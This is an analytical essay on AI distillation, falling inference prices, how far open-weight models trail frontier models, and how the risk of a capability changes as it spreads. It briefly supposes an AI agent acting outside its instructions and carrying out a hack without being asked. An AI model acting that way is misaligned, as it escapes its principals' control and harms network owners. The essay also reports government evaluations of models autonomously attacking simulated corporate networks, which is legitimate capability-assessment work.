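Distillation can reduce the compute needed for a training run much more sharply. In the Epoch AI essay's example, DistilBERT reached 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a saving of about 33-fold. That somewhat overstates the benefit, because DistilBERT did not quite match BERT. With diminishing returns, training an ordinary model to 97% of BERT's performance would also take less compute than BERT did, and the saving should be measured against that model.

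How the teacher's training compute is counted makes a larger difference. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, training the student takes 3. A developer that has to train both uses 103 units, while one that trains ten students from the same teacher uses an average of 13 per student. A follower that gets the teacher's outputs from someone else uses only 3 units, in addition to any payment for the outputs.

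Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the final model, partly because they can estimate it. This convention suits a developer following others' work, but it overstates how efficient training has become because it counts compute supplied by someone else as a software improvement. The same problem arises when a large model generates synthetic training data for a small one, and outsiders may be unable to tell from the finished model how much other models contributed to it.

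Distillation also advances the frontier less than other kinds of software progress do. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce much of its ability with less compute, but it does not let a developer train a more capable model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. It therefore produces mainly an access effect, and tends to narrow the gap that scale-dependent improvements widen. Frontier developers also use distillation. The essay's author thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5, in which case OpenAI also paid to train the teacher model.

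A distilled model is usually smaller than its teacher, so it costs less to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year, and attributes most of that reduction to distillation.

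## Market prices for using a fixed level of capability

Most organisations that use AI never train a model, so falling costs reach them through the price of running one. Developers publish prices per million tokens and charge less for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model writes). *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a paper on AI agents, lists September 2026 prices from $0.15 for input and $0.47 for output for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash to $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 5. These models differ in quality, so a price list alone can't show how the price of a given capability has changed.

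### Following the price of GPT-4's performance

Epoch AI picks a benchmark score, tracks the cheapest model to reach it over time, and fits a line to those prices, much as researchers do for training compute. The models below start with GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Each later model matched that score at a lower price than any before it. Prices are averages that weight input three times as heavily as output.

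| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these prices gives a decline of about 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold. The price fell very unevenly, dropping 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then barely moving for seven months.

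The measured rate of decline also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's fitted lines show the price of matching GPT-4 falling about 16-fold a year on MMLU and about 76-fold a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Across six benchmarks and several levels of performance, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest rates come from short periods. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, between May and December 2024. The rate of roughly 900-fold a year comes from fitting a line through four models and annualizing it.

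### When a cheaper token makes a dearer answer

The price of a completed task depends on how many tokens the model uses:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 2,000 tokens for a task, while a new one charges $2 and needs 20,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the task's price has doubled from 2 cents to 4. This often happens with reasoning models, so Epoch AI left them out of its series. For the models it kept, the cost of running whole benchmarks fell at broadly similar rates to the price per token.

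In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and priced the whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model had used by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in price at constant performance. The main estimates cover only the best-value models, leaving out any that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but the interval was 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

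Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Epoch AI's partly to counting tokens per task and partly to covering a later period and many more models. They also found that prices fell faster for stronger performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

A newer series from Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score with any model or setting. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched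 that score for about $0.0004 a question.

That 13-fold average overstates how fast prices fall in later years. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, prices in Epoch AI's data fall 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. On some tasks, the price stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

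### The rising price of the best answer

The price of the best available performance has risen, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark on the top-scoring model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even while token prices fall, if the last few points of performance take many more tokens. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold but a 1% improvement needs a hundred times more inference, so the best result costs ten times as much.

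The range of 3 to 18 is rough because only seven models set a record on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the other two benchmarks. A larger sample supports the idea that part of the progress comes from buyers spending more. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, performance improved about half as fast once the researchers held the price of running the test constant, but most of the progress on the other two benchmarks remained.

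Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs per task mostly reflect longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of a length that the models complete half the time, and that this percentage has not risen as the models improved. The best model can therefore become more expensive to run and still be much cheaper than a professional, though it is less of a bargain for someone who could use a cheaper model instead.

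### Prices across the whole market

The largest falls describe a buyer who always switches to the best-value model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the market as a whole, using 21,024 listed prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. His main index comes from a regression of the following form, which he re-estimated over successive 13-month periods:

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + ε

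Here p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, β is how much more buyers pay for greater capability, and δ_t is the effect of month t. The change in δ_t gives the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in log terms; 95% interval 10% to 59%). The average listed price rose slightly, and all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

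| Source | What the series prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model at a given score, without reasoning models | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run on best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
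| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Averaging across the market explains only some of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above each of two fixed levels of capability, and these prices fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. The period covered probably matters too, because Epoch AI's fastest falls came in 2024, before Zhu's index begins, and his index did not fall between January and July 2026. Prices per token also exclude any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

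Zhu's index is sensitive to benchmark questions leaking into training data. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs consistent with such leakage. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered his main estimate from 0.51 to 0.34 and an alternative estimate from 0.89 to 0.38. An estimate of price at constant capability depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the ranking does not.

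Zhu's data cannot show whether completed tasks became cheaper. Three versions of the calculation, covering different months, show the price per task rising by 36% a year, more than doubling, and falling by 38%, and their uncertainty intervals all include zero change. The main problem is the token counts, which come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that Zhu applied to all earlier months. He has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version. His sample also doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate, because it includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options.

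The range of 5- to 13-fold a year is more relevant to someone who wants one difficult task done and will use any model that can do it. A company that stays with one supplier's model can expect a much smaller fall, because the price of a model already on sale rarely changes. Zhu calculates that the price of an individual model falls by only 7% a year.

### Hardware, software and margins

A lower price can come from cheaper chips, software that needs less computing per task, or a seller accepting a smaller margin. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any hosting company can run one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among the best-value open-weight models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. They then divided these figures by 1.43, because hardware of a given performance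 had become 30% cheaper each year. They attribute the remaining factor of 3.2 or 3.3 to software, defined broadly to include better data and distillation.

Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition on margins:

GPQA Diamond: 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (software) × 1.15 (margins) ≈ 5.3

Mathematics: 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (software) × 2.5 (margins) ≈ 11.7

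The software factor is similar in both cases, while the margin factor ranges from negligible to large. The software factor is itself uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond. It also depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given score on that test fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than value for money, such as speed.

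The hardware adjustment may be too small because it counts only operations per dollar, while running a model also depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If hardware was improving in the same way in 2024 and 2025, some of the threefold gain came from better hardware. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's profit margin is relatively high, so chip prices can fall without chips becoming cheaper to make.

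The distinction between price and cost is especially important for frontier models. Even if Anthropic had spent half of its compute bill on serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, compared with at most 27% in the first half of the year, that compute would have cost about $4.9 billion, or 29% of revenue. Anthropic could then have cut its prices by more than half without selling below the cost of that compute. An outsider could not infer anything about efficiency from such a cut, but the cut would remove much of the revenue that funds research and training.

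Epoch AI's accounts of the causes differ in emphasis. Its review of 2025 describes the falling prices as a sign of both more competition and large efficiency gains, while the notes to its price series report no clear evidence of shrinking margins. Public prices are probably not enough to settle the question, because discounts to large customers are mostly secret. Even list prices can conflict. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, *Agent in a Bottle* gives $2 for input and $10 for output, while *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on recordings of brain activity, gives $5 and $30. At three parts input to one part output, the second price is 2.8 times the first, a bigger difference than the fall in Zhu's index over a year. The difference could come from a price change, a different sales channel or an error.

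### Whether cheap models undermine frontier revenue

Frontier developers pay for training partly out of revenue, so cheap substitutes could eventually slow the rise in training costs. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that they will. Customers who expect something better and cheaper within months have little reason to stay loyal, and developers with such brief leads will struggle to earn large profits from them.

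A simple calculation shows how severe this could be. Suppose a developer earns R dollars a year from a certain level of capability, has to match the falling market price, and sells the same amount of work each year. If the price falls by a factor of f a year, everything it will ever earn from that capability is

R ÷ ln f

If the price falls 13-fold a year, the total equals less than five months of revenue at the starting price. With Zhu's 1.7-fold fall, it equals almost two years. If customers also bought four times as much work each year as the year before, f in the first case would become 13 ÷ 4, and the total would rise to about ten months. A developer facing the faster price declines must therefore either find much more demand or keep releasing better models.

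In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier developers' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Zhu's data support him. The three largest monthly falls in the index came in February, May and September 2025, when new models entered the market. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February fall, but OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models accounted for most of the other two. The price war of 2025 was thus partly a leading developer undercutting its own older products. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Of the 203 models with prices in both July and August 2026, 72% had the same price in both months.

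Buyers seem to respond to price. Zhu weighted the prices of 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, by each model's share of the tokens used in 2025. The price at constant capability fell about 7-fold without the weights and about 22-fold with them, which suggests that usage was concentrated where value was improving fastest. But the data come from one marketplace, and the weights measure tokens used rather than money spent.

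A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. At September 2026 list prices, a mix of three parts input to one part output costs $10 per million tokens from Opus 5 and about 24 cents from Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash. If customers sent 90% of their tokens to the cheaper model and 10% to Opus 5, Anthropic would still receive 82% of the money. A fall in frontier models' share of tokens is therefore weak evidence that their developers are losing revenue.

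Revenue has grown quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. It considered such rapid growth in revenue per employee unusual for companies with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Despite years of steep price falls, the two leading developers have so far kept rapidly increasing their spending on compute.

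That evidence is strongest for the two companies that have kept releasing models people will pay extra for. It is much weaker for a developer that falls a few months behind and has to match the price of the cheapest equivalent model. Revenue can also keep growing for a while as margins shrink, particularly when investors will cover the difference. Cheap substitutes seem more likely to reduce the number of companies that can fund frontier training from revenue than to stop the leaders from doing so.

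## How long others take to obtain frontier capability

A cheap substitute can take revenue from a frontier developer only after someone has built it. The lag behind the frontier is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because their release dates are public and anyone can download and test them. Published estimates of this lag for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

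### Counting the lag for one pair of models

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 157.33 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55, was the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) to pass Kimi K3's score. It came out on 5 March, so the lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

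The gap in scores leads to the same estimate. On the day of the announcement, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48, about 5 points above K3. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points correspond to a little over four months.

Both models' scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty when it calculates an average lag. It re-estimates the scores from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. K3 would almost certainly meet that threshold against GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag would then be 84 days, counted from 23 April, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro.

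The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had said it would not release K3's weights until the end of July, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anyone who wanted to run K3 on their own machines had to wait about two weeks longer than its first users. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the day the weights become public and finds a lag of 95 days for K3, using a different index, from Artificial Analysis. A single test may show no lag. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the evaluator Arena ranked K3 above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding.

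The lag is harder to measure for capability levels that no follower has reached. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's score 180 days after its release. Averaging only completed catch-ups would omit that wait and understate the lag. Epoch AI avoids this by finding, for each day, the last date when the frontier was no better than the best open model available that day. The gap between the two dates is the age of the frontier that open models match on that day. It does not predict how long today's frontier models will stay ahead.

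Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka found that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a better open model appeared every 90 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days. A lag at release is therefore not comparable with an average lag, even when both come from the same index.

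### One model, seven lags

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. AISI tested it, as did its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a public calculation by the programmer yaroslavvb, also covers the model.

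| Source | What it measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding, by its own account | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 19 to 61 days |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
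| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, central scores | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

*The first and last lags are calculated from release dates.*

The shortest lag estimate comes from the developer itself, and CAISI's results are a reason to distrust it. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their scores were much closer, at 75.3%, 87.1% and 81.0% respectively. On one set of competition mathematics problems, all three scored at least 97%, which is too high to distinguish the models. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones.

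For general capability, estimates of a six- or seven-month lag deserve more weight than estimates of three or four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, supports the longer estimates. CAISI puts it about eight months behind the frontier, and the model's central ECI score implies a lag of eight and a half months.

AISI's study is the most detailed on cyber capability. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as the best of five months earlier. AISI also tested both models on simulated corporate networks. On one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was already below the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network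 results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and because a model may stall from poor planning as easily as from a lack of cyber skill.

AISI estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the frontier models they matched came out before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded, so the study doesn't show how long followers take to match a jump of that size. Epoch AI's later estimate, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October, suggests that the lag had at least stopped shrinking.

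### Whether the lag is shrinking

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier have increased slightly. Its October 2025 analysis found an average lag of three months since January 2023. From January to May 2026 the average was four months, or six if an open model had to beat the closed model's central score to count as having caught up.

The difference between three months and four is probably too small to mean much. The average gap in score was about 7 points in the older analysis and 8 in the newer one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter count than to the looser one. A 7-point gap would equal three months only if the frontier had been rising by 28 points a year, twice its fastest measured pace. So the older average is probably short partly because the analysis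 used a lenient definition of catching up.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to relying on any single series. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, because its makers design it to separate the models of the day and developers then train towards it until it no longer can. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure each era with its own benchmarks. At the start of an era, one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. The time open models took to match the first closed model halved with each new era.

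On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The first to match it was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released 16 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

A halving per era is still a fragile trend, with only three data points. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the eras in hindsight and the benchmarks partly by taste. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which has advanced by then. R1 scores about 4 points above o1-preview on the ECI, but 3 points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

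When closed models improve slowly, an open model can take a long time to match a breakthrough and still be close to the frontier at release. Raschka estimates that Llama 3.1-405B was only 71 days behind at release, although it came out 16 months after GPT-4. Closed models had improved so little in those months that it passed GPT-4 and nearly matched the newest of them at the same time. His other estimates of the lag at release range from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no steady trend between 2024 and 2026. The time it takes to match a given breakthrough has probably shortened since GPT-4, but the gap between the best open model and the best closed one has not clearly changed.

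### Models that run on a home computer

The best open models are far too large for a home computer. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. People with only such a card have to wait until the best small model matches a frontier capability.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The result held on several measures, including GPQA, MMLU and user votes.

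ECI scores from spring 2026 give a rough update. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April, scores 142.40, which the frontier had passed more than 15 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released on 14 April, scores 145.03, which the frontier had passed 363 days earlier. Qwen's 35 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, so the model would fit on a good consumer graphics card. However, compression reduces accuracy somewhat, and small models tend to be weak on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. A one-year lag therefore looks like a fair estimate for the best small model on benchmarks, but somewhat optimistic for general use.

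### Why the lag is months and not years

In the earlier worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget was about a year behind, and Scharre expected a lag of two to three years for a developer cut off from new chips. Real followers catch up faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Z.ai's best model was at most about seven months behind in June 2026.

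The same example shows how much of its disadvantage such a company has overcome. The frontier's effective compute grew by a factor of 9.9 a year, so a lag of four to seven months means having between a quarter and a half of the leader's effective compute. A follower that does this on a tenth of the budget is making up a factor of roughly 3 to 5 by means other than spending. If software improves tenfold a year, the central estimate for followers, that factor is only about 1.3 to 3.

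Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within 2 points of GPT-5 on the ECI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about 9% as much training compute as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Much of the explanation is that the followers are well funded. An average lag for open-weight models measures only how far the best publisher of weights trails the frontier at each moment. Investors valued Z.ai, one such publisher, at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. DeepSeek has raised billions, Axios reports, and Amazon is one of the world's richest companies. Once such a company publishes its weights, everyone else's lag falls to the same figure, regardless of what they could have afforded to train.

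Followers also copy methods, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, though DeepMind had disclosed little about it by then. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, some with several times less compute.

Copying does not fully explain how quickly followers catch up. The leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models, and they can pay researchers more. A follower that learned a new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so Moonshot had probably begun the work before Fable 5.1 existed. Parallel progress must explain at least part of such a short lag.

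AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports the view that Chinese laboratories keep up because DeepSeek gives away a base model of nearly frontier quality and the others concentrate on post-training. If so, several laboratories that appear independent rely on DeepSeek's pre-training, and they would all fall further behind if DeepSeek stopped publishing its base models.

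### The distillation allegations

Some of the missing factor may come from distilling the leaders' own models. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has also long complained about the practice.

Anthropic's allegation against MiniMax involves over 13 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model takes only around 4 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

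But the count of exchanges comes from the accuser, a direct competitor, and does not show how much the resulting model improved. Lambert himself points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to build and pay for itself. Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but does not eliminate it, consistent with the savings in the earlier experiments and the factor of 3 to 5 above. AI Proem's informants thought that building on DeepSeek's open models was a more efficient way of "copying the homework" than distillation.

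A model's release soon after a rival's is poor evidence of copying. Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. Fast Company Middle East notes that nobody has suggested Z.ai borrowed from Opus to build GLM-5. Six days is too short for a training run, and GLM-5 scores almost 9 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the ECI.

If distillation matters a great deal, the leaders could limit it by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. The measured lag might then shrink even if the lag behind the best existing model grew, because the comparison includes only models that outsiders can test. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that a laboratory may have reached a given level privately well before the public date.

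### Who can use, change, run and build these models

Capability has clearly spread in the sense that more people can use it. Most frontier models are available to paying customers on release, and the cost of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Open-weight models also have a large market. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. These figures come from different months, and token volume doesn't measure users or revenue, but Fireworks' volume would be hard to explain if only hobbyists used open models. Cloutier and colleagues also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

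Fewer people can modify a model than can use one, though this group has grown as well. An API customer can change only what the developer allows, while a user with the weights can retrain the model, compress it or remove its refusals. Others quickly compressed GLM-5 and re-released it in a version that runs offline. Legal permission to modify models varies more than technical ability does. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download under several kinds of licence. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use, and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted.

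Running a large open model takes data-centre hardware, even for a single user. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are among Nvidia's most powerful. Renting makes small amounts of use affordable. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. A criminal group or a university department could pay for many such attempts. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of agents continuously, takes a large share of a data centre. Few organisations own data centres, and releasing model weights for free doesn't change that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controls more AI computing power than any other company.

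The ability to build a strong model has spread too, but only among organisations with a lot of money. Within a year of GPT-4's release, Anthropic was the only other developer with a model that scored at least as high on the ECI. Within a year of GPT-5's release in August 2025, nine other developers had matched it: Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, the American start-up Thinking Machines (narrowly), and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI had already observed in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier.

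The number of companies that can reach last year's level has grown from two to ten, but the number that set new records has grown only from two to three. From September 2024 to the beginning of September 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the ECI. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. OpenAI and Anthropic had set every earlier record since GPT-4.

Everyone else depends on what this small group of builders decides to publish, and those decisions can change quickly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in an essay, but by April 2026 the company was preparing a new generation that would reportedly be closed at first. Alibaba has shown signs of moving the same way, while Baidu, another Chinese developer, went from closed to open after R1. On Raschka's measure, a user willing to run a Chinese model was 93 days behind the frontier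 on 3 December 2026, compared with 177 days for a user restricted to American open-weight models.

The supply of strong open models also depends on how much compute their developers can get. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to advanced chips while American companies are building data centres at record speed. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap in AI between the two countries may be widening. Chinese companies could make up some of the shortfall with smuggled, rented or better domestic chips. If the best open developers fell behind or stopped publishing their models, users would keep every model they had already downloaded, but they could not train the next one themselves.

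## Which risks come from the newest models and which from capability that has spread

A capability that has spread stays available, but whether it becomes more dangerous over time depends on how it could cause harm. Some harms require only a certain level of capability, regardless of who has it. Others require an advantage over a defender or rival. A third kind comes from a new system whose developer does not yet know how it will behave.

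| What the harm depends on | Example | What happens as the capability ages |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute level of capability | Expert help with making a dangerous virus | More people can cause the harm, unless society builds defences or restricts something else they need |
| An advantage over defenders or rivals | Breaking into a network whose owners have weaker tools | The advantage shrinks as others catch up, but lasts against those who don't |
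| The newness of the system | An AI agent that acts outside its instructions | The developer learns how its model behaves, while others start building models as capable |

When a fixed level of capability is enough to cause harm, the risk depends more on how many people have it than on how far the frontier has since moved. Suppose ten organisations have a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of causing one. The combined chance is about 0.1% a year. If a million people later have the same model, and each is a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 63% a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worried about inventions that let small groups cause mass destruction. He imagined a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials.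 He argued that civilisation would probably not survive this unless it became much better at preventing misuse, because a large population always includes a few people who would use the bomb.

A government or company with the best model might use it to outmanoeuvre its rivals, but the model gives it little advantage once they have an equally good one. Risks that depend on such an advantage therefore come mainly from the newest models, and each lasts about as long as rivals take to catch up.

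The risks from a model being unfamiliar also shrink as testers and users learn what it does. Automated AI research is another risk from the newest models, because it would begin with the most capable systems and could speed up the development of their successors before anyone had studied them.

Hacking fits all three descriptions, because a given attack takes a certain amount of skill, it works best against people with poor defences, and an agent might carry it out without being asked. Hacking is also the dangerous capability with the best public measurements.

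### A simulated attack on a weak network

The 32-step simulated attack on which AISI tested GLM-5.2 is called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to take over all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

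In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has since finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The agencies first published this result before the weights were available, but Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 100 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the lag was a little over three months when measured by first completion. It was longer when measured by average progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months before it. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

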